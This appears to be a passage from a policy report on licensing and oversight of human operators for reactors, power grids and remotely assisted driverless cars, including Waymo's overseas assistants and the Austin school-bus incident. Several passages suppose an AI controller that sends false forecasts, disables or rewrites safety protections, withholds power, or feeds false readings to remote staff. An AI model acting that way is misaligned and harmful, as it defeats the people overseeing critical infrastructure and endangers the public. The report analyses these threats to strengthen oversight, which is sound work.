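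As with Cigna's doctors, speed is strong evidence only when it is extreme. In November 2025 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of a nurse practitioner who had signed orders for medical equipment in what Bloomberg Law's *Nurse Practitioner's Fraud, Kickback Convictions Hold on Appeal* (2025) calls "impossibly short time clusters". But the orders also contained inconsistent information, and she had not done the patient assessments she attested to. Radiology Business' *Teleradiologist shares 'harrowing' story of being arrested mid-interpretation* describes how police arrested a specialist in good standing in 2017 for reading ultrasound exams in five minutes or less, which may well be all the time an experienced reader needs.

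Firms need to be liable because they set the workload. GMAC saved money by paying one man, Stephan, a low wage to sign instead of training enough people to read the files, and punishing him alone would have left that saving in place. The penalty also has to exceed the saving and apply everywhere the firm operates. GMAC argued in Maine that the Florida order applied only to Florida loans. Making the chief executive personally liable, as in The Radiology Group's settlement, is probably a better deterrent than a fine that shareholders pay.

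These three elements could carry over to a human-operator rule, but the radiology cases also depended on people who knew what was going on. Reddy's employees testified that he had told them to falsify the records, and The Radiology Group's director of operations went to court. If software had written the drafts, fewer people would have known. At the water utility, only the engineer is certain to know that she isn't reading the requests, and she would risk her licence by saying so.

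## Who may operate the controls of a reactor or a power grid?

A US reactor operator's licence covers particular controls at a particular plant, unlike an engineer's licence, which covers a profession. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, has long examined each operator individually. In 2026 it added a second kind of licence for some new reactors, and people hold this one simply because a plant employs them. Only humans can hold either licence, but the rules mostly restrict which people may touch the controls and leave a lot of room for control by software.

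### The strict model

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations covers most existing plants, and Part 55 covers their operators. Only Part 55 licence holders and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls. A licensed operator must also be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running, according to the NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976).

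Part 55, *Operators' Licenses* (1987), in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines controls as equipment whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away. Control rods are the obvious example of controls. Other equipment, such as the valves that send steam to the turbine, can change the power indirectly. Part 50 allows people to use it only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls.

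To get a licence, a candidate takes a written exam that samples 14 topics, including reactor theory, heat transfer and how control and safety systems fail. The candidate then takes an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant and usually a session on a simulator. The candidate must already have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant or a simulator. The plant may write the exam, but the NRC must approve it. A candidate who fails must wait two months to reapply after the first failure, six months after the second and two years after each later one.

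After that, operators have a medical examination every two years, an operating test every year and a written exam as part of a requalification programme that lasts at most 24 months. They must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume their duties.

These repeated checks are a big improvement on a licence based on one old exam, but they don't guarantee practice at controlling anything. A shift counts if the operator holds a licensed position on the crew and carries out its duties, and at a plant that runs steadily at full power, those duties can be mostly watching.

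### A licence that comes with the job

Part 50 was a poor fit for many new designs because the NRC had built it around reactors cooled by ordinary water, as the agency explained when it approved an alternative, Part 53. According to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026), the NRC published Part 53 on 30 March 2026 and it took effect on 29 April. Developers can choose whether to use it. NRC staff had expected developers to rely more on autonomous operation, even for systems important to safety, and wanted rules that reconsidered the role of humans.

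Part 53 requires individually licensed operators, much as Part 55 does, at plants where safety depends on what operators do. Other plants are "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" and can use generally licensed reactor operators, whose licence comes with the job.

eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five criteria for the second class:

- The plant meets its safety limits in an accident without relying on human action.
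- A risk assessment confirms this for the events that the developer has analysed.
- The developer has not assigned any function required for safety to a human.
- No credible human error can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure credibly requires someone to step in by hand.
- The plant's backup layers of protection don't depend on important human actions either.

The NRC decides whether a design qualifies when it approves the plant's operating licence. Operators at a qualifying plant do not apply for their own licences, because eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* automatically licenses "any individual employed in a position that may involve the manipulation of the controls", provided the person observes its restrictions. The licence ends when the person leaves that position, under eCFR's *Cessation of individual applicability*.

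The plant must still train and test the operators it hires. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the NRC must approve the training and exams before the plant uses them. Trainees must work the controls of the plant or a simulator. The plant must give the NRC the chance to attend exams, and must take off duty anyone who fails a requalification exam until they pass a retake.

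| | Individual licence under Part 55 | General licence under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The NRC, after an application | The regulation, when the person takes the job |
| First exam | Written exam and operating test to NRC standards | The plant's own exam, within an approved programme |
| Who can waive the exam | The NRC | The plant, within its approved programme |
| Later tests | Operating test every year, plus a written exam | At an interval set in the plant's programme |
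| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Set by the plant's own programme |
| When it ends | After six years, or on leaving the employer | On leaving the position |

Generally licensed operators must also follow the plant's procedures, stay off drugs and alcohol, and report a felony conviction to the NRC within 30 days. The NRC cannot refuse an operator in advance, but it can suspend an individual's licence for breaking the rules or for conduct that makes the plant less safe.

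### The regulator's reasons

The NRC received 915 comments on the draft of Part 53, and its replies explain several of these choices. Part 50 fixes the minimum number of licensed operators per shift, while under Part 53 each plant proposes its own staffing for NRC approval. NRC (2026) argues that this matches staffing to the plant's design and the operators' workload. A fixed number written for large water-cooled plants would make little sense for a small reactor that needs no operator action in an accident.

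However, the NRC refused to drop its record-keeping rules because it wants to be able to audit operators' exams later. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, had asked it to stop requiring plants to keep the exam answers, and pointed out that the US Navy doesn't keep them. A plant must keep a generally licensed operator's exams, answers and grades for as long as the operator works there. Uber lacked this kind of evidence when it had to prove that its reviewers were competent. But these records wouldn't show whether an operator paid attention on an ordinary night.

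Another commenter objected to the six-year limit on individual licences, which the NRC kept as a periodic check that operators are still competent. The general licence has no such limit. The NRC explains the difference most clearly in a later proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). It considers it appropriate to evaluate operators directly where they may affect public health and safety, and it doesn't expect generally licensed operators to have any role in safety functions.

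That argument is sound if the only danger is a release of radiation, because examining people whose mistakes can't hurt anyone would waste public money. The general licence also carries more authority than an ordinary operator's individual licence. The NRC treats people who hold it as equivalent to senior operators, because they may direct the work of other licensed operators.

### Outside signals that change a reactor's output

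Part 53 also changes the rules on load following. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* uses the term for automatic adjustments of a plant's power to expected demand in response to "externally originated instructions or signals". A grid company's computer or an AI system that manages power for a group of data centres could send these signals.

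eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows load following if at least one of three things can immediately refuse a demand: an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits, an automated control system, or a licensed operator. Because one is enough, a plant can rely on automation alone to refuse demands.

The same section relaxes the old requirement of consent. Part 53 normally requires a licensed operator to monitor the plant while somebody uses equipment other than the controls, but this requirement doesn't apply during load following. A plant's staffing plan must still provide enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually, but they don't have to consider any particular change in output.

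If a load-following reactor received 288 instructions a day, as one of the water utility's pumps does, its operator would not have to approve any of them. This is more transparent than the utility's arrangement, because nobody can mistake the operator for the person who chose the output. It is also safer than having the operator hurry through 288 approvals, provided the automatic limits work.

The weakness is that the grounds for refusing a demand don't cover harm to the grid. There must be some means of refusing a demand that could challenge the plant's safe operation, or that the condition of its equipment rules out. Suppose an AI system sends ten 300-megawatt reactors a false forecast of low electricity demand on a freezing evening, and all ten drop to 20% of their output. The grid loses 2,400 megawatts, but neither ground applies, because each reactor is safe and its equipment can handle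 the change.

An operator at one of those reactors might become suspicious and try to raise the output again. But the displays that Part 53 requires show the plant's temperatures, pressures, radiation and safety systems, and an operator who sees only these cannot tell a false forecast from a true one.

### Shutting down from wherever the operator is

eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires every plant under Part 53 to give its licensed operators the means to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location". This applies even to a self-reliant plant, where by definition nobody needs to shut the reactor down to keep the public safe. The rule is more specific than the EU AI Act's stop-button requirement, because operators must be able to start the shutdown from where they are.

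However, the wording doesn't require the operator to be in a control room next to the reactor, so an operator in another city with a dependable connection could satisfy it. Operators at a self-reliant plant must also be able to receive its data, send operations and maintenance staff promptly, and carry out their part of the emergency plan. Being able to send staff helps an operator who is far from the equipment, but the plant then needs other people who can reach it.

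A shutdown button gives limited protection against a bad controller. The clause doesn't require the command to travel by a route that the control software cannot block, although other rules on safety systems and cybersecurity may. Pressing the button also stops the reactor from supplying electricity, so if the controller is withholding power from a city, a shutdown would complete the cutoff.

### Microreactors that run by themselves

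Part 57, proposed on 1 May 2026, would go further for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. These reactors range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts and could power remote towns, military bases or industrial sites. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary of the plan, mentions reduced roles for operators, targeted inspections instead of full-time on-site inspectors, and design features and programmes that would allow off-site or autonomous operation.

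The proposal keeps general licences for operators at plants that don't depend on them, but would not require these operators to have medical examinations. The NRC accepts that at some of these reactors, very long periods may pass before anyone needs to adjust the reactivity by hand. Operators would keep their licences as long as their job might one day involve doing so. Someone could therefore hold a licence for years without operating a reactor, though the plant would need a programme to keep that person proficient.

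Developers also want one person to be able to run several reactors. When a commenter on Part 53 asked for a way to operate multiple remote plants from one centre, the NRC replied that an operator's licence can already cover all of a company's comparable units. It added that nothing prohibits an operator from holding a licence at more than one plant, as long as the company that holds the plant's licence employs them. Some operators at existing sites with several reactors hold such licences. The general licence also covers the "facility or facilities" where the person works. Part 53 sets no maximum number of reactors per operator, so the limit would come from the staffing plan that the NRC approves for each plant.

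Watching more reactors could even make operators better at the job. If each microreactor needs a manual adjustment once every two years, an operator with one reactor gets almost no practice, while an operator with twenty makes about ten adjustments a year. But a faulty software update or a grid disturbance could affect all twenty at once, and the same person would have to deal with them all. Even if every reactor shut itself down safely, twenty towns would lose power.

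Part 57 does not appear to have been finalized by early December, although a presidential order set a deadline of 23 November 2026. On 28 October, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order. The older licensing system may also change, since the NRC has proposed a 553-page overhaul that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation.

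### Certified operators on the power grid

The people who run the high-voltage grid have a different kind of licence, a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which requires passing an exam. NERC writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards. One of these, PER-003, requires three kinds of organisation to staff their real-time operating positions with certificate holders: those that oversee reliability across a wide area, those that operate transmission lines, and those that keep supply and demand in balance.

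A NERC certificate shows general competence in running a power system, such as balancing supply with demand and handling emergencies. Because it isn't tied to one control room, an operator can take it to another employer. Operators have to learn the local network through their employer's training, which other NERC standards cover. Applicants for a reactor licence are tested on the particular plant, which would be the better model for a water utility whose forty pumping stations each have their own quirks.

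Under PER-003, a person without a certificate may perform reliability tasks at one of these positions only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed there, who keeps ultimate responsibility. This provision applies to personnel. If it also applied to software, every AI system in a grid control room would need a certified supervisor at the same desk.

Software already does much of the work of running a power grid. Automatic generation control, which grid operators have used for decades, sends power plants new output targets every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. The targets change too often for anyone to approve each one. A certified operator watches the system, deals with larger problems and can take over. If an AI system replaced the old calculation and also decided which plants should run, the operator's certificate would still be valid.

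### Could an AI system set the output while a qualified person watches?

Suppose the owner of a self-reliant reactor connects an AI system that chooses the reactor's output while a generally licensed operator watches the screens. One could object that Part 53 bars "anyone" other than a licensed operator from manipulating the controls.

In ordinary English, "anyone" means a person. The rest of Part 53 supports that reading. It defines automation as a device or system that carries out a function or task, and it requires developers to describe which functions they have assigned to people and which to automation. If "anyone" included software, even a simple automatic controller that moved a control rod would be illegal.

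Another objection starts from CustomsMobile's *Operator license requirements*, a copy of another section of Part 53, which says "a person" needs a licence to perform an operator's function. The general definitions in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) include companies among persons. If an outside AI company's system moved the control rods directly, the NRC could perhaps argue that the company was operating the reactor without a licence. The company would reply that its software was part of the plant's approved automation. The NRC's argument would fail if the system only sent signals for load following, because Part 53 expressly allows them.

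The operator rules would probably not prevent the arrangement. The operator has a valid licence, monitors the reactor and can shut it down, which is enough to satisfy Part 53, as it would be for Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Part 50 would be a greater obstacle because it requires the operator's knowledge and consent, but an operator can consent to every change without thinking about it.

The stronger safeguard is the NRC's review of the plant before it opens. The developer must submit a concept of operations that explains what people and automation will each do, in normal running and in emergencies. During the review, a cautious regulator could ask what the AI system decides, what it was tested on and who can overrule it, and could refuse the licence if the answers were bad. But that protection depends on the regulator's judgment, and a later regulator under pressure to approve reactors quickly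 could judge differently without changing the operator rules.

### Rules written for accidents

The case for general licences depends on the finding that a plant needs no human action for safety. "Safety" here means protecting people from radiation, and the five criteria test whether that protection holds despite human error and broken equipment. Neither kind of failure is a good model of a controller that works perfectly but pursues the wrong goal.

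If a plant has two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a risk assessment that treats the failures as independent will estimate that both fail together about once in a million demands. An engineer can reasonably call that acceptable. But if a controller had access to both safeguards and was trying to disable them, the failures would no longer be independent and the estimate would not apply.

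Some designs protect against such a controller because the physics of the fuel makes the chain reaction die down as the fuel heats up, whatever the software commands. The criteria encourage such designs, which may do more to prevent a meltdown than any number of licensed operators. But a developer can also meet the criterion on human error with "engineered protections against human failures". A protection that stops a tired person from pressing the wrong button might not stop software that can rewrite the protection's settings.

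The NRC's security regulations cover attackers, disloyal insiders and cyberattacks, and Part 57 would require a cybersecurity programme. A regulator could treat an AI controller as a possible disloyal insider and require that none of its commands can defeat the safety systems. But the five criteria don't require that analysis, and a controller the plant chose and installed is easy to leave off a list of attackers.

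Under one of the drug and alcohol programmes proposed with Part 57, plants would need procedures for people whose "character or actions" suggest that they cannot be trusted, and the NRC lists honesty, carelessness and apathy among the traits to consider. The procedures would apply to operators whom the NRC doesn't expect to have any role in safety, but the operator rules contain no comparable check on the software that runs the reactor.

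Even complete protection against radiation would not settle who controls the electricity. A plant that is safe without people can still need them to keep it running. Somebody has to repair it, and Part 53 requires a licensed operator to directly supervise fuel loading, with no other duties at the time, unless the plant can refuel while running. Cotra's argument that AI systems depend on people for electricity is about this kind of work. The NRC's test covers what happens to the public if nobody acts in an accident, but not whether the staff could notice a controller misusing the plant or keep supplying electricity after switching it off.

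## May the operator work from a distance, or from another country?

Part 53 of the NRC's rules lets a reactor operator start a shutdown from any location. Road traffic regulators have had to go into more detail, because driverless cars already carry passengers and send requests for help to people in distant offices. The best-documented case is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Some of the people who help its cars work in the Philippines.

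### Driving, advising and watching

The Department of Motor Vehicles regulates driverless cars in California. The January version of its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a remote driver as a natural person outside the driver's seat who does all or part of the driving in real time, for instance by steering or braking. This direct control makes someone a remote operator. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it can't manage, and may give it a new goal, but does not drive.

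Both definitions cover only human beings. If a company used a second AI system to handle its cars' requests for guidance, nobody would need a licence for that job, although the DMV could presumably examine the second system as part of the car's software.

Someone who only watches is harder to classify. Under section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A car is therefore not travelling autonomously under the Act while someone watches it on a screen, ready to brake, even if they never intervene. BSI's definition of remote driving uses much the same test.

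Waymo describes its remote assistants in terms that keep them on the other side of that line. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company wrote that they "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" in case they need to step in. Instead, the car contacts them when it is unsure. Closer monitoring could make a company's assistants drivers in law, which gives the company a reason to avoid it.

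The requirements depend on how the person's job is labelled. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), remote operators and people who only advise the vehicle both need a driving licence, but remote operators must also have held theirs for three years and have no negligence points on it. A person who drives a heavy truck remotely may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. The committee lists no such limit for someone who only advises the truck.

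Some remote tasks are hard to classify. Waymo told Congress that a US-based team could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane, though the team had done this only in training. Even if the car does the steering, a regulator could count the person as driving under California's definition, which includes people who perform "part" of the driving task. Tesla's case is clearer, because its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

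### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

On 4 February 2026 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants worked overseas. He was answering Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Markey had written to seven companies about remote assistance the day before, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Peña said of the assistants, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site.

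According to Waymo's letter of 17 February, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds that half of the whole assistant workforce is overseas and that those overseas need a local driving licence, not a US one. None of the other six companies uses assistants abroad.

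Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update in December 2025. If all of them had been on the road at once, 70 assistants would have had about 44 cars each, close to the forty pumping stations on one screen in the invented utility's contract. That workload is manageable if cars rarely need help and don't all need it at once. Outsiders can't check how often cars need help, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

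Many cars sometimes get stuck at once, so an average of 44 cars per person is a poor guide to the workload at those times. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the traffic signals went out and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The committee's overview reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

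Waymo's main defence is that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice, usually resolves the question by itself, and can reject a suggestion. All seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo also said that it checks its assistants' driving and criminal records and tests them at random for drugs. If Waymo's account is accurate, an assistant in Manila has much less power over a car than a driver in the front seat does. But an assistant's answer can determine what the car does next, as happened with a school bus in Texas.

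### The wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

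This account comes from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus illegally.

Citing the incident, Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old images. The NTSB found that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, which makes both explanations less likely. The foreign-licence policy applies to staff overseas, and the connection to Michigan is one of Waymo's faster ones. The car was also stationary, so the situation changed little while the question was being transmitted.

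The incident is stronger evidence against Waymo's defence. The car had behaved correctly until a human gave it false information, and its ability to reject advice didn't help. The car asks for help only when it is unsure, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The wording of the question may also have mattered. A person can answer a yes-or-no question in a second, but someone who had to describe what the bus was doing might have noticed the stop arms. The NTSB has not said what images the assistant saw.

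Training assistants in how to respond to school buses might have prevented this error, as might a rule that a car stopped for a bus must stay stopped until the bus moves. Requiring assistants to work in the United States would not have prevented it.

### How much the delay matters

Markey's office asked the companies for their one-way delay, the time information takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's figures were 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those overseas. A car going 30 miles an hour covers 13.4 metres a second, so the distances are easy to work out:

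| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance travelled at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | 3.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 2.7 m |
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 | 1.3–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 6.7 m |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 | 4.0 m |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 4.5 m |

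Motional's images take longer to reach an office in the US than Waymo's take to reach the Philippines, which gives some support to Waymo's argument that the network matters more than the distance. But Markey's office is right that Waymo's own figures show a disadvantage to working from overseas, since its overseas delay is two-thirds higher than its domestic one.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. Someone steering remotely sees an obstacle late, and the command to brake arrives late too. Over Waymo's overseas link, the two delays would add up to half a second, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 6.7 metres, not counting the person's reaction time. Over its domestic link, the car would travel 4.0 metres. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

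The delay from an overseas link is less important for an assistant who answers a question. Waymo says advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means three seconds, a car at 30 miles an hour would travel 40 metres in that time, and the link's round trip would account for about 6.7 metres of it. The time a person needs to understand the scene matters far more. According to the report, no research or federal standard has identified a delay that makes remote assistance dangerous.

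The case for a limit is therefore strongest for Tesla, whose staff may drive its cars remotely. Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case figure for the delay. At its maximum of 10 miles an hour for remote driving, a car travels only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but that is enough to hit a pedestrian standing next to the bumper.

### What Congress and California did next

Markey's office promised a bill on where assistants may work, how long the delay may be, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. No such bill appears to have followed by early December 2026.

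On 22 May, a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill, by 62 votes to 2, according to the Office of Congressman Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*. The bill would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers to be "physically located within the United States or any territory", as quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The law firm Sidley writes in *The BUILD America 250 Act* that the requirement probably reflects concerns from the Senate hearing.

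Yet the bill would not affect most of the cars the hearing was about, because it applies only to commercial vehicles, meaning those of at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. Sidley notes that most robotaxis fall outside it, so Waymo could keep using its staff in the Philippines. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, explains that a different committee is responsible for vehicle design and safety standards, and that it had passed its part of the transport legislation without major provisions on autonomous vehicles.

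For trucks, the bill would also require remote drivers and assistants to hold a licence to operate a commercial vehicle, so companies would have much less to gain by classing remote drivers as assistants. The manufacturer would take over the duties of a human driver while the vehicle drove itself. School buses and trucks with hazardous loads would still need a person on board.

After the November elections, Davis (2026) pointed out in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House never voted on the bill. But Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee from January, has said he won't start from scratch. The rule on location may therefore return.

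California, by contrast, lets remote staff work abroad. On 28 April, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of the state's new rules in their final form. The DMV then confirmed to the Assembly committee that a licence from another country counts as valid. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police and firefighters. Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds, which directly addresses the 53-minute call. The committee's overview mentions no limit on the number of cars per person, but a company that can't answer within 30 seconds on a busy night will need more staff.

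Federal law might displace rules like these. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February, would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In September, Minneapolis considered requiring a human behind the wheel. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, describes protecting drivers' jobs as a bigger motive than safety.

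### Supervisors in Germany, companies in Britain, masters at sea

Germany has separate rules for supervising a driverless vehicle and for steering one remotely. Its Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as training and a driving licence. This standard is more demanding than California's and suits the work better, because judging whether an automated system is behaving normally is closer to engineering than to driving. The Act does not require a separate supervisor for each vehicle.

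A German ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial allows people to steer vehicles remotely from a control station within approved areas. It treats the person steering as the driver. A limit on vehicles per person is hardly necessary, since one person cannot steer two at once.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act gives a company the oversight role that German law gives a person. When a vehicle travels with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator has to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The Act doesn't specify how many vehicles each employee may oversee and leaves most of the detail to regulations. This could work well, because the licensing authority can inspect the whole control room, including its shifts, screens and staffing, and revoke the licence if the company understaffs it. But the quality of the rule depends on regulations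 that a minister can change.

In shipping, the person in charge is the master. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships, and a joint working group of its committees agreed on the main principles in 2023. Under these principles, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, however autonomous it is. The master must have the means to intervene but need not be on board. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at any moment, though one master may be responsible for several ships under certain conditions.

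Moving the master ashore creates a legal problem. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the country whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over the ship and its master, officers and crew. But the police and courts of the country where a remote operations centre is located have authority over everyone inside it. If a ship registered in Norway has its master in an office in Singapore, the Norwegian authorities need Singapore's help to search the office.

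Shipping also offers a solution to the argument over foreign driving licences. Ships have had international crews for generations, and a country doesn't make every foreign officer sit its own exams. It can recognise another country's certificates once it is satisfied with that country's training and standards. California accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff, but a licence from Manila doesn't show that someone knows what the stop arm on an American school bus means. A recognition scheme could accept the licence and add a test on the differences.

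### A person the local police can't reach

Representative Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican, wrote to the US transport secretary that people abroad could influence traffic in the United States without being subject to its laws, and that someone might make a reckless decision and "not face the consequences". He also worried that foreign staff might not understand English or American road signs, and asked whether they could listen to recordings of passengers.

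His example, a fatal crash in California, doesn't help his case because the commercial driver who caused it was in the state at the time. But his point about consequences is sound. If an assistant in Michigan lied to investigators, a US court could order that person to testify, and a prosecutor could bring charges. If the assistant were in the Philippines, both would need help from another government, which is slow and may not be worth seeking for anything less than a death. A state also can't put points on a licence it didn't issue.

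If the law punishes only the individual, moving the job abroad comes close to an exemption, but if it punishes the company, the company can still face fines or limits on its fleet wherever the staff are. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber did not need to question the reviewers in Kraków, because Uber had to prove what they had done.

California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, where previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit. But the state has weaker powers over individual offences. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to the manufacturer, but the law sets no penalty for receiving one.

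Company liability has limits, though, because the foreign desk may belong to a contractor with no assets in the country, and the records may be on the contractor's servers. A regulator that allows a foreign desk should therefore require a domestic company to be liable for it and to keep a copy of the logs in the country.

### Pressure from another government

Fining the company doesn't help if someone forces its employee to act. Markey warned that overseas centres were more exposed to "physical takeover by hostile actors", who might gain control of thousands of vehicles. By Waymo's account, attackers would get less control than that, because its assistants can't steer and only the team in the United States can move a stopped car. But anyone who seized the office in the Philippines could withhold help or answer the cars' questions falsely. That is still a serious power, because one wrong answer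 sent a car past a bus that was loading children, and a hostile group could give wrong answers repeatedly.

A government is also more likely to compel a company or its staff quietly, through its own courts and security laws, than to take over by force. An employee who tells the customer may be breaking the law at home. An employee with family in that country is easier to threaten than one who lives elsewhere.

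Moving the job back to the home country reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since people can be bribed or blackmailed anywhere and hackers don't need to enter the building. Limiting what any one team can do is better protection. Waymo's arrangement is a fair model in this respect because one team can move a car and another team, in a different country, can give it advice. A water utility could similarly let staff abroad acknowledge alarms and request changes, but allow only staff at home to change pressure limits.

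### Broken links and chosen pictures

Every remote arrangement needs a plan for when the connection fails. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to put itself into a minimal-risk state if the radio link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to the link. Several of the companies that answered Markey design their cars to do this anyway, usually by pulling over.

A stopped car is safe for its passengers, but it can block a fire engine, and somebody has to drive it away or collect it. California now requires companies to report such stops, including how long each lasted and whether the car obstructed an emergency vehicle.

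A pumping station can't stop safely the way a car can pull over, so its automatic fallback schedule has to last until a trained person arrives. The rule should state that person's travel time, because a technician three hours away is little help if the station's tank will overflow in one hour.

Even when the link works, a remote operator has only the measurements and images that the system transmits. A person at the station can also hear a bearing grinding, smell gas or notice water where it shouldn't be. In Waymo's arrangement, the software also determines when to contact a person and how to word the question, so it contacts no one if it wrongly rates itself able to handle a situation. Each of these choices is sensible for a company with thousands of cars, but together they give the software control over when the human takes part and what the human knows.

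Relying on a controller's own reports is risky if the controller is faulty and worse if somebody has tampered with it, because false readings would look exactly like true ones at the remote desk. A second sensor can report to the desk by a route that the controller can't alter, and the operator can be given the ability to look at any station at any time without waiting for a question. Adequate staffing is also necessary, since nobody with forty stations will look at one without a reason.

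### Why remote work is still worth allowing

A law could avoid these problems by requiring the operator to be on site, but that would create others. An operator who can close a valve remotely doesn't have to walk into a flooded pumping station, a gas leak or a substation fire. Small, isolated towns often can't attract their own specialist, but one control room with a specialist always on duty can serve twenty of them. And if a lone operator at an isolated site falls ill, nobody is in control.

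Remote staff can also help after an accident. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The child reported minor injuries. A driver at the scene could have done the same and also got out to help, but an empty car with no remote staff could not have called the emergency services or moved to the kerb.

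One argument for staff in distant time zones is that they can cover the American night while properly awake. In winter, 2 a.m. in San Francisco is 6 p.m. in Manila.

Only the last of these benefits requires the remote person to be in another country. The case for remote work is strong, but the reasons for moving it offshore are mostly cost and the supply of staff. A legislator can accept remote work and still restrict offshore work for equipment on which many lives depend.

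### A law against remote access to power plants

Lithuania has done this for part of its electricity supply. Solar and wind plants and large batteries often come with software that lets the manufacturer monitor, update and sometimes switch off the equipment over the internet. In November 2024 the Lithuanian parliament amended the electricity law to stop certain foreign companies from remotely accessing the control systems of such plants above 100 kilowatts. The ban applies to companies from countries that the national security strategy treats as threats, in practice mainly China. It took effect for new plants in May 2025, and owners of existing ones had a further year to comply.

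Lithuania's law depends on who controls the access, whereas the American transport bill depends on where the person is located. The American rule would stop an engineer in Canada from advising a truck in Texas but would allow a foreign-owned company to do so from an office in Ohio. The Lithuanian rule would let a contractor in Canada monitor a solar farm. It is better suited to guarding against compulsion by a hostile government, while the American rule is better at keeping witnesses and records within a court's reach.

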